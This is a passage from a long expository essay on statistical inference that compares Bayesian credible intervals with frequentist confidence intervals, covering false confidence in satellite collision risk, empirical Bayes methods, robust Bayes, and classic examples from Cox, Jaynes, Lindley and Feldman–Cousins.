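The proof starts with a region around the true value that is small enough for the posterior to put little probability in it. The rest of the parameter space then has a high probability, although it doesn't contain the true value. For example, with a single measurement of standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, the posterior density is never above 0.4, so the region within 0.06 of the true value never has more than 4.8% of the probability. The false statement that θ lies outside this region therefore gets a probability of at least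 95% in every repetition, even though the 95% intervals in this problem have exactly 95% coverage.

Balch and colleagues conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". The theorem alone does not establish this. Any continuous probability distribution has to give tiny regions a low probability, including one around the true value, and nobody would ask about that region because nobody knows where the true value is. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that some of the affected statements are trivial and that their existence alone may not be a serious concern. The satellite case is more worrying because operators have a practical reason to ask about one small region.

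Even there, a Bayesian can use the averaging result. If the true distances in many close passes are spread as the flat prior assumes, about 0.5% of the passes with a calculated collision probability of 0.5% would end in a collision. The mistake would then be to treat a 99.5% chance of avoiding a collision as safe enough, when a collision could destroy two satellites and scatter debris. Operators can act on much smaller probabilities, as a NASA team does by treating anything above 0.044% as high risk.

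Balch and colleagues reply that no fixed threshold detects collisions reliably. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, NASA's threshold detects 91% of impending head-on collisions. At 20 times it detects 65%, and above about 34 times it detects none. A Bayesian might accept this, because when the uncertainty is that large, a collision on any one pass is so unlikely that moving the satellite may not be worth the fuel. That answer depends on whether the true distances are distributed as the prior assumes, which operators would need to check against their records.

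Balch and colleagues instead recommend drawing a confidence region around each satellite's estimated position and acting whenever two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. With regions of four standard deviations, operators would miss at most 0.23% of real collision courses. But poor tracking data make the regions large, so they overlap often, and operators would have to move satellites more often or collect more data.

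Cunen and colleagues agree that the Bayesian calculation misleads, but they attribute this to using a vague prior on the positions to answer a question about distance. They recommend a confidence distribution, which is a curve over the possible distances built so that its bounds have correct coverage. They simulated satellites that were barely on a collision course, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00. As the tracking errors grew, the Bayesian probability of safety rose, while the confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only about 5% of data sets.

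Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, answer that confidence distributions have false confidence too. In their example, the true distance is 2, and the confidence distribution often assigns a high value to the false statement that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that satellite operators need only one-sided statements, for which the confidence distribution works. The reply supports the diagnosis of Cunen and colleagues in the satellite case, but not their broader claim that confidence distributions are free of false confidence.

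*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) works through several examples, the more extreme of which involve curved functions of several parameters, such as distances. *Possibilistic inferential models*, a 2025 review, rejects the claim that false confidence affects only trivial statements. In that review, an ordinary default prior and 25 normal observations are enough to give a false statement a high probability too often.

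According to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), a false statement can get a high probability because it can cover many values, each wrong but not fully refuted by the data. Their probabilities may all be small, but they add up. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) adds that without prior information there is no reason to think a set of values more likely just because it is larger.

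Both papers favour measures in which the support for a statement and the support for its negation need not sum to 100%. Using Martin's scores for single values, described earlier, we can calculate the support for a statement as 100% minus the highest score of any value that contradicts it. Suppose the reading is 5 and the true value is 5.2. The false statement that θ is not between 5.14 and 5.26 has a posterior probability of 95%. The highest-scoring value that contradicts it is 5.14, which scores 89%, so the statement has only 11% support. The true statement that θ is above 3 still has 95% support, compared with a posterior probability of 98%.

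This removes false confidence but often leaves questions unanswered. With the poor tracking data described above and a best estimate of a head-on collision, neither "collision" nor "no collision" would have much support. That may be a fair summary of the evidence, but the operators still have to decide whether to move the satellite.

### Where the two kinds of interval agree

In simpler problems, credible and confidence intervals usually agree closely once there is a moderate amount of data. Suppose we record n decay times and use a prior that is flat in the decay rate. The coverage is the same for every true rate:

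| Number of decays | 95% upper bound | 95% lower bound | 90% two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 95.9% | 93.8% | 89.8% |

With ten times as much data, the errors in the one-sided bounds shrink to between a quarter and two fifths of their original size, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error in the two-sided interval shrinks to about a tenth, in proportion to 1/n, because the errors at its two ends nearly cancel.

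In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that the Jeffreys prior does better than this. In smooth problems with one parameter and continuous data, the coverage error of its one-sided bounds also shrinks like 1/n. This makes it a matching prior, a prior chosen so that credible intervals have nearly their stated coverage. For decay times, its intervals have exactly their stated coverage for any n. Robert cites Welch and Peers as evidence that Bayesians and frequentists usually disagree very little about intervals.

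We can also work backwards from the confidence bounds to the prior that would reproduce them. Let F(y; θ) be the probability of a reading of y or less, and f(y; θ) its density, and suppose that readings tend to rise with θ. The confidence bounds at all levels together define a curve over θ with density −∂F/∂θ. A posterior density is proportional to π(θ) × f. The two agree if

π(θ) = −(∂F/∂θ) / f

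Fraser derives this formula, as do Bitioukov and Krasnikov (2018) in *The relation between frequentist confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals*. The formula gives a flat prior for a reading with a fixed normal error and the Jeffreys prior for a mean lifetime.

In other problems the formula gives a different prior for each reading, so no prior chosen in advance can match the confidence bounds exactly. Fraser shows that this happens if the standard deviation of a normal reading depends even slightly on its mean. Bitioukov and Krasnikov show it for counts, by spreading the probability of each count evenly over the gap to the next whole number. The resulting prior varies between 1/μ and a flat prior, depending on where the reading falls in the gap. For ordinary whole-number counts, the flat prior reproduces the standard upper confidence limit, and the prior 1/μ reproduces the lower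 one. The Jeffreys prior, 1/√μ, is a compromise between these two priors.

With enough data, the choice of prior hardly matters. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the best estimate, with a width set by the Fisher information, so credible intervals become approximate confidence intervals. For the experimenter who expected θ to be near zero when it is really 3, coverage rises from 41% with one reading to 86% with 10 readings and 94% with 100.

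The theorem assumes that the model is smooth and correct, that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, that the true value is not on a boundary, and that the prior gives some weight to the values around it. In Fraser's first example the true value is on a boundary, and in Stein's example each new reading adds a parameter. The theorem also does not establish how much data is enough.

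Liu and colleagues tested how often Bayesian intervals contain the true value, using simulated data sets of 100 observations each. In one set of simulations, both the average and the spread of an outcome depended on several predictors. When the coefficients were drawn from the prior, the Bayesian regions had the right error rate. When the coefficients were fixed, joint regions for all the coefficients often had too high an error rate, especially with ten predictors. In another set, based on a model that psychologists use for test scores, the Bayesian intervals mostly contained the true value as often as they should, and were sometimes wider than necessary. The results suggest that standard Bayesian practice is often, but not always, reliable with samples of this size.

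### Whether coverage is the right test

Robert never claimed that credible intervals have correct coverage, so his case does not depend on close agreement, and a shortfall gives him no reason to worry about the interval from the observed data. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) makes a related argument against using confidence as a guide to what to believe. Coverage describes repeated sampling and does not show whether θ lies in this particular interval. Neyman said much the same about his own intervals.

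But Bayesians cannot ignore error rates altogether. Someone who believes a prior should also expect 95% of the intervals it produces to contain the true value, because the averaging result follows from the same rules of probability. If an experimenter used many such priors and only 62% of the intervals contained the true value, that would be good evidence that the priors were poor. Robert can consistently reject the stricter demand for 95% coverage at every possible θ, because an experimenter who is almost certain that θ is not 4 has little reason to worry about 11% coverage there.

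People who use a prior without believing it cannot use that defence. Liu and colleagues think this describes most Bayesian work in psychology, where researchers seldom explain how their priors relate to their beliefs. They quote the statisticians Nancy Reid and David Cox, who reject any method that would, "if used repeatedly, give systematically misleading conclusions". For researchers who don't believe their priors, Liu and colleagues propose keeping the Bayesian regions but changing the error rate attached to them. A computer simulates data from parameter values on the edge of a region, searches for the value that, judging by the simulations, fits the observed data best, and reports the resulting error rate instead of the Bayesian one. When Liu and colleagues tested this method on simulated data, the corrected rates were reliable in almost all conditions, but each correction needed a search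 of 50,000 steps.

Wasserman calls methods that combine Bayesian calculations with frequentist guarantees "Frasian". One of them predicts the next observation. For each candidate value, we add it to the data and use the Bayesian model to calculate how probable each observation is, including the new one. We drop the candidate if it ranks among the least probable 5%. If all the observations come from the same source, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank, so the remaining candidates include it at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the prior or the model is wrong, but the range of predictions is narrower with a good prior than with a bad one.

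## Estimating the prior or allowing for a range of priors

Credible intervals miss too often when the prior does not match how the true values vary. If we measure many similar quantities, we can use the measurements to estimate how the true values vary. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes.

The tagged jets are a simple case, because the physicist in the earlier example can estimate the prior without finding out where any particular jet came from. The detector tags 70% of bottom-quark jets and 2% of all others, and the physicist guessed that 10% of all jets come from bottom quarks. If the real share is s, the detector tags a fraction 0.7s + 0.02(1 − s) of all jets. Suppose it tags 880 out of 10,000. Setting the fraction equal to 0.088 gives s = 10%, so about 80% of the tagged jets come from bottom quarks. The guess gave the same answer, but this estimate has a known error range, roughly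 78% to 81%.

The same method works for twins. If a hospital's records show that 400 of 600 pairs share a sex, about a third of the pairs must be identical, since all identical pairs and half of the fraternal ones share a sex.

### Robbins's formula

For counts, we can sometimes get the answer without working out the prior at all. Suppose that each case has its own average θ, drawn from an unknown prior π(θ), and that we record a Poisson count x for each case. Over all cases, the probability of a count of x is

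p(x) = ∫ [θˣe^(−θ)/x!] π(θ) dθ

The posterior mean of θ for a case with count x is

E[θ | x] = ∫ θ × [θˣe^(−θ)/x!] π(θ) dθ / p(x)

Since θ × θˣ/x! equals (x + 1) × θˣ⁺¹/(x + 1)!, the integral on top is (x + 1) times p(x + 1). Therefore

E[θ | x] = (x + 1) p(x + 1) / p(x)

The prior no longer appears, and we can estimate p(x) and p(x + 1) by counting cases. The American statistician Herbert Robbins derived this formula in the 1950s. The table shows its results for one year of claims from 9,461 customers of a European car insurer.

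| Claims in the year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 7,840 | 1,317 | 239 | 42 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated θ | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 6.00 | 1.75 | – |

For customers with one claim, the estimate is 2 × 239/1,317 = 0.36 claims a year. Most of them were unlucky rather than bad drivers. The estimates for five and six claims are unreliable because they depend on so few people. If we assume the prior is a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, and fit it to all the counts, those two estimates become 1.34 and 1.57.

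In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, Robbins also calculated how much a known prior can reduce error. If the true averages follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error of the posterior mean is one eleventh that of the raw count. He presented empirical Bayes as an alternative to default priors, writing that the problem of an unknown prior is "not eliminated by the adoption of arbitrary rules" such as those of Jeffreys.

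### Neyman's welcome

Neyman had objected to Bayes' theorem in 1937 because the prior was usually missing, but he was enthusiastic about Robbins's formulas. In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (1962), he recommended teaching them in elementary courses.

He imagined a doctor who works at two clinics and sees a patient at each with a test count of 5. Clinic A's records contain 100 earlier patients with a count of 5 and 200 with a count of 6, so Robbins's formula estimates the patient's true average as 6 × 200/100 = 12. At Clinic B the corresponding numbers are 1,000 and 500, so the estimate is 3. Clinic A's numbers are what we would expect if all its patients had a true average of 12, in which case a count of 5 is an unusually low reading. Robbins had shown how to make systematically the kind of correction that an experienced doctor makes informally.

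Neyman also gave an example from genetics where the prior comes from theory. A hybrid plant, which carries one dominant and one recessive gene, fertilizes itself and produces a plant with the dominant trait. By Mendel's laws, the new plant has a 1/3 chance of being purebred and a 2/3 chance of being another hybrid. If it then fertilizes itself and all ten of its offspring show the dominant trait, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it is purebred to 90%. Neyman had no objection to this calculation.

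He objected to priors that come neither from data nor from the nature of the problem, rather than to the theorem itself. He called the use of such priors "dogmatic", and it made no difference to him whether their defenders said that we may use them or that we must.

Even with Robbins's method available, Neyman would not treat every parameter as random. He would for patients at one clinic, but not for the number of defective shoes in batches from San Francisco and New York, or for the effects of different chemicals on cancer. He conceded that this choice is "a subjective matter".

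Robbins had a result for those cases too, which Neyman called the second breakthrough. Suppose we have many unrelated problems in which θ is either −1 or +1, and we take one reading with standard deviation 1 for each. If we treat each problem separately and go by the sign of the reading, we are wrong 16% of the time. Robbins instead used the average of all the readings to estimate how many of the θ's are +1, and moved the cutoff accordingly. If 10% are +1, the cutoff moves from 0 to about 1.1 and the error rate falls to 7%. This works even if every θ is a constant, because a long list of constants still has a proportion of +1's that we can estimate.

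Neyman warned that some people would find the rule "revolting", since the decision about one manufacturer's shoes would depend on defects in its competitors' shoes. With the new cutoff, we also misclassify about 54% of the cases in which θ is +1, compared with 16% before. The overall error rate still falls because we rarely misclassify the other 90% of cases.

### Why plug-in intervals are too short

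Robbins's formula gives a single estimate, and an interval requires more information about the prior. Suppose that many true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance A, and that we measure each once with a standard deviation of 1. The readings then have variance 1 + A, so we can estimate A from their average square. If we knew A, the 95% credible interval after a reading of y would be

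wy ± 1.96√w, where w = A/(1 + A)

With A = 1, this is the interval y/2 ± 1.39 from earlier sections. The simplest empirical Bayes interval, the plug-in interval, is this formula with an estimate in place of w.

Plug-in intervals are too short because they treat the estimate as exact. With n readings, the usual estimate of w is 1 − (n − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared readings. If there are ten readings and the true value of A is 1, S is below 8 in about 5% of repetitions. The estimate of w is then negative, and replacing it with zero gives all ten intervals zero width.

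Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, corrects for this by adding 2y²(1 − w)²/(n − 2) to the variance w. If ten readings give an estimated w of one half, the interval widens from ±1.39 to ±1.47 for a reading of 1 and to ±2.02 for a reading of 3. The larger reading needs a larger correction because the prior pulls it further towards zero, so an error in the prior has more effect. With 1,000 readings the correction is negligible. Morris (1977), in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, reports an application in which such intervals were still 37% shorter than confidence intervals and contained the true values more often than claimed.

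More readings do not help if the prior has the wrong shape. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that if we assume a normal prior but the true values are not normal, a 95% interval may contain the true value only 74% of the time, averaged over all cases. This worst case occurs when the true values vary much less than the measurement errors. The reading then has almost no influence, and the interval is practically the prior mean plus or minus 1.96 prior standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of a distribution can lie that far from its mean. Their rule of thumb is that coverage stays within five percentage points of 95% when w is at least 0.3.

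To repair the interval, they keep its centre and widen it until the average coverage is at least 95% for every prior with the right variance. With w equal to one half, y/2 ± 1.39 becomes y/2 ± 1.63, which is still shorter than the confidence interval, y ± 1.96. They also recommend using the fourth moment of the true values (the average fourth power of their distance from the mean), which usually makes the interval shorter. When they estimated how growing up in different parts of the United States affects later income, their intervals were on average 12% to 25% as long as the ordinary ones.

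The guarantee is for average coverage over all cases, so coverage can be much lower in some of them. For y/2 ± 1.63, the worst prior puts about 93% of the true values at zero and the other 7% at a distance of 3.7 from zero. The interval almost always contains the true values at zero, but it contains the others only about a third of the time. Armstrong and colleagues accept this because no interval can guarantee 95% coverage in every case and still be much shorter than the ordinary interval. An average guarantee is reasonable for someone comparing hundreds of areas, but not for someone who only cares about one area that might be unusual.

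Another option is to estimate the whole shape of the prior. In *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Xie (2026) proves that intervals are much harder to estimate this way than posterior means. A posterior mean depends on fairly smooth features of the prior, and for counts Robbins's formula obtains it from the data alone. The ends of an interval depend on finer details, which measurement error blurs, so the error in coverage shrinks only logarithmically with the number of cases. An error proportional to 1/log n would only halve between a thousand cases and a million. In simulations, Xie's intervals did better than this rate suggests and stayed close to their stated coverage. Intervals based on a normal prior were usually shorter but sometimes missed the true value far too often. The intervals of Armstrong and colleagues, which use only the prior's variance, were often wider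 than necessary.

Standard estimates of the prior's shape also make intervals awkward to construct, because they usually put all the probability on a few isolated values, and the posterior then does too. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) avoids this by requiring a smooth prior, and again aims for the right coverage on average.

We can also give the unknown prior a prior of its own and average over it. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) compares this with a plug-in method on simulated neighbourhood data. Depending on the outcome, the plug-in 95% intervals contained between 50.2% and 88.6% of the true values, while the fully Bayesian ones contained between 94.5% and 98.4% and were typically only 10% to 20% wider. Someone still has to choose the second prior, so the original objection applies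 to that choice too, but with less force, because thousands of cases provide evidence about how the true values vary.

### Which cases belong together

Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, illustrates how far combining cases can reduce error. He takes 1,500 true values in two clusters, one between −1.7 and −0.7 and the other between 0.7 and 2.7, and measures each with a standard deviation of 1. The readings alone have an average squared error of 1. Someone who knew all the true values, but not which reading belonged to which, could reduce the error to 0.563. Empirical Bayes reduces it to 0.571 without that knowledge.

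These gains are real even if one cluster consists of traffic accidents and the other of flood damage, and they might satisfy an insurer setting next year's rates. But Efron says that if we want a probability for one particular flood claim, we should not mix in traffic accidents. The analyst has to decide which cases are relevant, and may not be able to settle this from the data.

For a constant of nature, there may be no relevant cases. The electron's mass has one value, and we have no reason to treat it as a random draw from a list of other particles' masses. Measuring the electron again improves the likelihood but provides no information about a prior. A team searching for a new particle could combine its result with those of past searches, but most of those found nothing, so the estimated prior would put nearly all its probability near zero and pull a genuine signal towards zero, as happened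 to the exceptional 7% above. Empirical Bayes therefore answers Neyman's second objection, that the distribution is unknown, but not his first, that a constant has no distribution.

### Using a set of priors

Morris arranges these methods by how many priors they allow. A textbook Bayesian allows one, and a frequentist allows every prior that puts all its mass on a single value. Empirical Bayes is in between and uses data from many cases to choose among the priors it allows. With only one case, there may be no basis for choosing. Robust Bayes then keeps all the priors, calculates a posterior for each and reports the range of results.

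Suppose an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 1 gives a reading of 1. Several experts agree that the prior is normal with standard deviation 1, but their choices for its mean m range from −1 to 1. Each posterior is normal with mean (1 + m)/2 and standard deviation 0.71.

| Prior mean m | 95% credible interval | Probability that θ is positive |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.39 to 1.39 | 50% |
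| 0 | −0.89 to 1.89 | 76% |
| 1 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 92% |

The combined range is −1.39 to 2.39. It is slightly wider than necessary, since −1.17 to 2.17 has at least 95% probability under every prior in the set. A reader who accepts any of these priors can use the result without saying which one.

The combined range is almost as wide as the confidence interval, −0.96 to 2.96, so the prior information has narrowed the interval only slightly. With more data, the intervals from different priors would differ less. If 100 readings had an average of 1, the combined range would be 0.79 to 1.20, hardly wider than the interval from a single prior.

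James Berger, who also defends default priors, has long argued for this kind of analysis on the grounds that nobody can state a prior exactly, so the set stands in for a single prior. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed a general theory of imprecise probability, did not think that a precise prior had to exist even in principle. Suppose someone would buy a ticket that pays £10 if θ is positive for at most £5, and would sell it for at least £9.20. For Walley, that gap described the person's beliefs correctly, and there need not be a fair price between the two.

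Neither view determines how large the set should be. If the experts allow m to be between −2 and 2, the range grows to −1.89 to 2.89, which is wider than the confidence interval. If they allow every m, (1 + m)/2 can be any number, so the range is unbounded. More data would not help, because after any number of readings a sufficiently extreme m can still move the posterior as far as we like. So a robust Bayesian who expresses total ignorance by allowing every m learns nothing from the experiment.

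Armstrong and colleagues similarly point out that, in their own problem, requiring 95% posterior probability for every prior and every data set would mean reporting all possible values, except any that the assumed moments rule out. They require only that, before the data are seen, the interval have a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever the prior. The confidence interval y ± 1.96 also meets that requirement. But after a reading of 1, someone whose prior had a mean of −10 would give the interval from −0.96 to 2.96 a probability of less than one in a million.

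That person would also have been very surprised by the reading, which is nearly eight standard deviations from what the prior predicts. We could therefore keep only the priors for which the reading is within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. Then m has to be between −1.77 and 3.77, and the combined range happens to have the same endpoints. This gives a usable answer, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and we have used the reading twice, first to choose the priors and then to update them.

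Berger has also studied another kind of set, built around a single prior that may be wrong. For example, we might give 90% weight to the normal prior with mean 0 and 10% to any distribution at all. After a reading of 1, the interval −0.89 to 1.89 then has a probability of between 84% and 96%, instead of exactly 95%. This range is informative even though part of the prior is unrestricted, but it depends on the 90% weight, which somebody has to justify.

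### Leaving out the prior for nuisance parameters

An unknown prior is less of a problem if it covers only nuisance parameters, such as the calibration of a detector. Ritmeester (2026) argues in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* that we do not need a prior over such parameters if we are willing to ignore some of the data.

The method uses a summary of the data, T, whose distribution depends on the parameter of interest θ and on nothing else. Bayes' theorem for T is

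π(θ | T) ∝ π(θ) × f(T; θ)

where f(T; θ) is the probability, or density, of T. The nuisance parameters do not appear, so every possible prior for them gives the same posterior. Ritmeester notes that the method implicitly uses a set of priors, as robust Bayes does. Here the set can include every nuisance prior without making the answer useless.

For instance, suppose the readings are normal with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we want to know the ratio μ/σ. We can use the summary from the marginalisation paradox, which is the average reading divided by the measured spread. To calculate a credible interval from this summary, we need a prior for the ratio but not for σ.

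The interval has a weaker meaning than an ordinary credible interval. Ritmeester claims that people who hold the prior for θ should give the interval 95% probability when they have seen only the interval, but they may give it a different probability once they have seen the data. For example, readings of 1 and 3 give the same T, and therefore the same interval, as readings of 0.1 and 0.3, because the method discards the size of the readings. Someone who already believes that σ is about 1.4 would conclude from the first pair that the ratio is probably near 1.4, and from the second that it is probably near 0.14. An experimenter who has studied the data cannot forget them, so the guarantee mainly helps readers who see only the published interval.

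A suitable T must also exist. In a counting experiment with an uncertain background b, the total count has mean μ + b, so its distribution depends on b as well as the signal μ. If we know that b cannot exceed some value, we can still bound the probability of each count. Ritmeester also allows such bounds, but they can make the interval much wider. In an example with readings between −1 and 1 from an otherwise unknown distribution, the 95% interval for the mean is at least twice as wide as a full Bayesian one once there are enough readings. With few readings, it can be narrower than the comparable confidence interval because it uses the prior for the mean.

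The method can also turn an ordinary significance test into evidence that a Bayesian can use. If a test rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, someone who learns only that the test rejected the hypothesis should multiply the odds against the hypothesis by 0.80/0.05 = 16. This requires no prior for nuisance parameters if both rejection rates stay the same for all values of those parameters. Otherwise, bounds on the rates give a more cautious factor.

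Ritmeester proves these results and checks several of them by simulation. The results could be useful for the Large Hadron Collider models with thousands of nuisance parameters, if physicists can find suitable summaries. But the intervals still need a prior for the parameter of interest, and Neyman and Fraser objected to such a prior when the parameter is a constant of nature.

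## The charge that confidence intervals mislead once the data are seen

Neyman's confidence intervals need no prior, but Bayesians reply that these intervals have a serious fault. A procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions can still produce an interval that is clearly wrong given the observed data.

### A negative reading of a positive quantity

Suppose an instrument measures a quantity θ that cannot be negative, such as a mass, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. It returns −2. When θ is zero, 2.3% of readings are that low or lower. The central 95% confidence interval is −2 ± 1.96, or −3.96 to −0.04, which contains only values that θ cannot take.

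The 95% is still correct for the procedure. If θ is zero, the interval misses it in 5% of repetitions, and in half of those misses the whole interval is negative. But a physicist who gets −2 knows that this is one of the misses, so the 95% does not measure how reliable this particular interval is.

A flat prior on θ ≥ 0 avoids this problem and, as mentioned earlier, gives a 95% upper limit of 1.05.

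Counting experiments have a similar problem. In an example from *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014), a detector records five events in a year when its team expected nine from background alone. The standard 90% upper limit on the signal is 0.27 events a year. If the detector records the expected nine events the next year, the limit from both years combined rises to 1.06 a year, so twice the data gives a weaker result. With a flat prior, the Bayesian limit falls from 3.88 to 2.95.

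### Two bubbles from a submarine

The second standard example has no impossible values. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) presents it as a rescue. A lost submarine releases two bubbles, each from a random point along its length, and the rescuers want to find the hatch at its midpoint. In units of submarine length, the bubbles' positions are two observations from a uniform distribution of width 1 centred on the hatch's position, θ.

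The range between the bubbles contains θ when they come from opposite halves of the submarine. That happens half the time wherever the submarine is, so the range is a 50% confidence interval.

Now suppose the bubbles are more than half a length apart. They cannot have come from the same half, so θ must be between them, and the rescuers can be certain of a "50%" interval. If the distance d between the bubbles is less than one half, the range contains θ in a fraction d/(1 − d) of the repetitions with that distance:

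| Distance between the bubbles | Share of ranges that contain θ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% |

The distance is above one half in a quarter of repetitions, and the range then always contains θ. In the other three quarters, the range contains θ only a third of the time, so overall it contains θ in 50% of repetitions.

The width of the interval is also misleading. The hatch is within half a length of both bubbles, so if the bubbles are 0.9 lengths apart, the hatch must lie in a range 0.1 wide, but the confidence interval is 0.9 wide. If the bubbles are 0.1 apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a range 0.9 wide, but the interval is only 0.1 wide.

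Morey and colleagues also describe a procedure that uses only the order of the two observations. It reports every real number if the first is larger than the second and nothing otherwise, which gives it exactly 50% coverage. Neyman's theory gives a reason to reject this procedure, because he also wanted intervals to exclude false values as often as possible. But he never offered the stated percentage as a measure of belief in one interval. Morey and colleagues quote him as saying that we merely decide to behave as if the interval contained the true value. That position is consistent, but rescuers with one attempt want to know how far they can trust the interval they have.

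### Jaynes's verdict

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bayesian intervals were better in general, not just in odd cases. In *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals* (1976), he compared the two methods on a series of common problems and preferred the Bayesian answer each time.

In *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2018), Li, Shang and colleagues work through one of his problems with new numbers. A device cannot fail before an unknown time T, after which failures occur at a known rate of one per unit of time. Three trials give failures at times 10, 12 and 15. On average a failure comes one unit after T, so we can estimate T as the average failure time minus one. The shortest 95% confidence interval based on this estimate is 10.2 to 12.2. But one device failed at 10, so T cannot be later than 10, which rules out the whole interval. A flat prior gives a 95%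 credible interval of 9.0 to 10.0.

Li and colleagues quote Jaynes's claim that we can safely draw conclusions from confidence intervals only when they "happen to agree with Bayesian intervals after all".

The example is weaker evidence for this verdict than it looks, since frequentists have their own reasons to avoid the average. The earliest failure time contains all the information about T, and an interval based on it runs from 9.0 to 10.0, half the width of the interval based on the average, with the same coverage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this narrower interval, but they point out that frequentist theory allows both, so somebody has to choose. They cite the statistician Herman Chernoff's advice to begin by thinking like a Bayesian and justify the answer afterwards.

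### Lindley's result

Lindley's 1958 theorem shows when the agreement can be exact. It concerns Ronald Fisher's attempt to turn confidence statements into probabilities, which Dawid (2020) reviews in *Fiducial inference then and now*.

Let F(y; θ) again be the probability of a reading of y or less, and suppose it falls steadily from one to zero as θ rises. Over repeated experiments, F(y; θ) is equally likely to take any value between zero and one, whatever θ is, which gives confidence bounds their coverage. Fisher assumed that this still holds when y is known and θ is the uncertain quantity. The curve of confidence bounds described earlier, with density −∂F/∂θ, then becomes a probability distribution for θ, called the fiducial distribution. Leonard Savage, a Bayesian, called this "a bold attempt to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian eggs".

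Lindley asked when some prior would give the same distribution. If one does, then

−∂F/∂θ = π(θ) × (∂F/∂y) / m(y)

where ∂F/∂y is the density of the reading and m(y) is a factor that does not depend on θ. The ratio of the two slopes of F is therefore a function of θ divided by a function of y. That is possible only if F depends on the difference between some function of y and some function of θ. On those two scales, the reading is the parameter plus an error whose distribution never changes, and the prior is flat. According to *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020), the converse also holds under smoothness conditions, so such a prior exists if and only if the problem has scales of this kind.

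Decay times qualify because the logarithm of a decay time is the logarithm of the mean lifetime plus an error with a fixed distribution. This is why the Jeffreys prior matched the confidence bounds exactly in the earlier example. The bounded measurement does not qualify, since θ cannot be negative. If we ignore the boundary, the fiducial distribution after a reading of −2 puts 97.7% of its probability on negative values.

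If Jaynes was right, Lindley's theorem implies that confidence intervals are fully satisfactory in few problems. But the theorem concerns exact agreement between confidence and Bayesian intervals at every level, and approximate agreement is much more common, as the decay times in an earlier section showed. The theorem also doesn't establish which method is at fault when the two disagree.

### Cox's two instruments

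Frequentists can repair the submarine interval without a prior. In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, Cox (1958) imagined a coin toss that decides which of two instruments measures θ. One instrument is much less precise, and the experimenter knows which was used.

Suppose the standard deviations are 100 and 1, and we want a lower bound with 95% coverage. The obvious method subtracts 1.64 standard deviations from the reading, which is 164 for the poor instrument and 1.64 for the good one. If only overall coverage matters, we can subtract less on average by using 128 for the poor instrument and 5 for the good one. Coverage is then 90% with the poor instrument and almost 100% with the good one, which still averages 95%, but the average amount subtracted drops from 83 to about 67.

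Cox, who posed this example as a significance test, thought such a procedure was "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand. An experimenter who used the poor instrument has a bound with 90% coverage, and it is irrelevant that the coin might have landed the other way. Cox therefore recommended calculating error rates only over repetitions that use the same instrument. More generally, we should hold fixed any feature of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ, which Fisher called an ancillary statistic.

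The distance between the bubbles is such a feature, because it does not depend on where the submarine is. Among repetitions with the same distance d, the point halfway between the bubbles is equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − d)/2 of the hatch. The halfway point ± (1 − d)/4 therefore has 50% coverage for every d. A flat prior gives the same interval, but this argument did not use one. The new interval and the range between the bubbles have the same average width, a third of the submarine's length.

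This answers the submarine example well, and Cox did not need invented priors to give it. He thought Bayes' theorem was appropriate when a random procedure with known probabilities had selected the population, and otherwise kept prior information about θ out of statistical inference. But we can hold only so much of the data fixed. If we keep only repetitions with exactly the same observations, coverage is either 0 or 100%, as in Neyman's objection to invented priors. A single reading of −2 has no useful ancillary feature, so Cox's method cannot help there.

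### Feldman and Cousins's ordering rule

For the bounded measurement, Feldman and Cousins used a freedom that Neyman had left open. His method requires a set of readings with 95% probability for each candidate θ, but it does not specify which readings. The central interval leaves out 2.5% on each side. This excludes −2 from the set for every allowed θ, so no candidate survives. Feldman and Cousins choose the readings differently:

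1. For a possible reading x, find the allowed value of θ that makes x most probable. This is x itself if x is positive, and zero otherwise.
2. Divide the probability density of x under the candidate θ by its density under that best value. The ratio is R = exp(−(x − θ)²/2) if x is positive or zero, and R = exp(xθ − θ²/2) if x is negative.
3. Add readings to the candidate's set, starting with the highest R, until the set has 95% probability.
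4. Repeat this for every candidate, and keep those whose sets include the actual reading.

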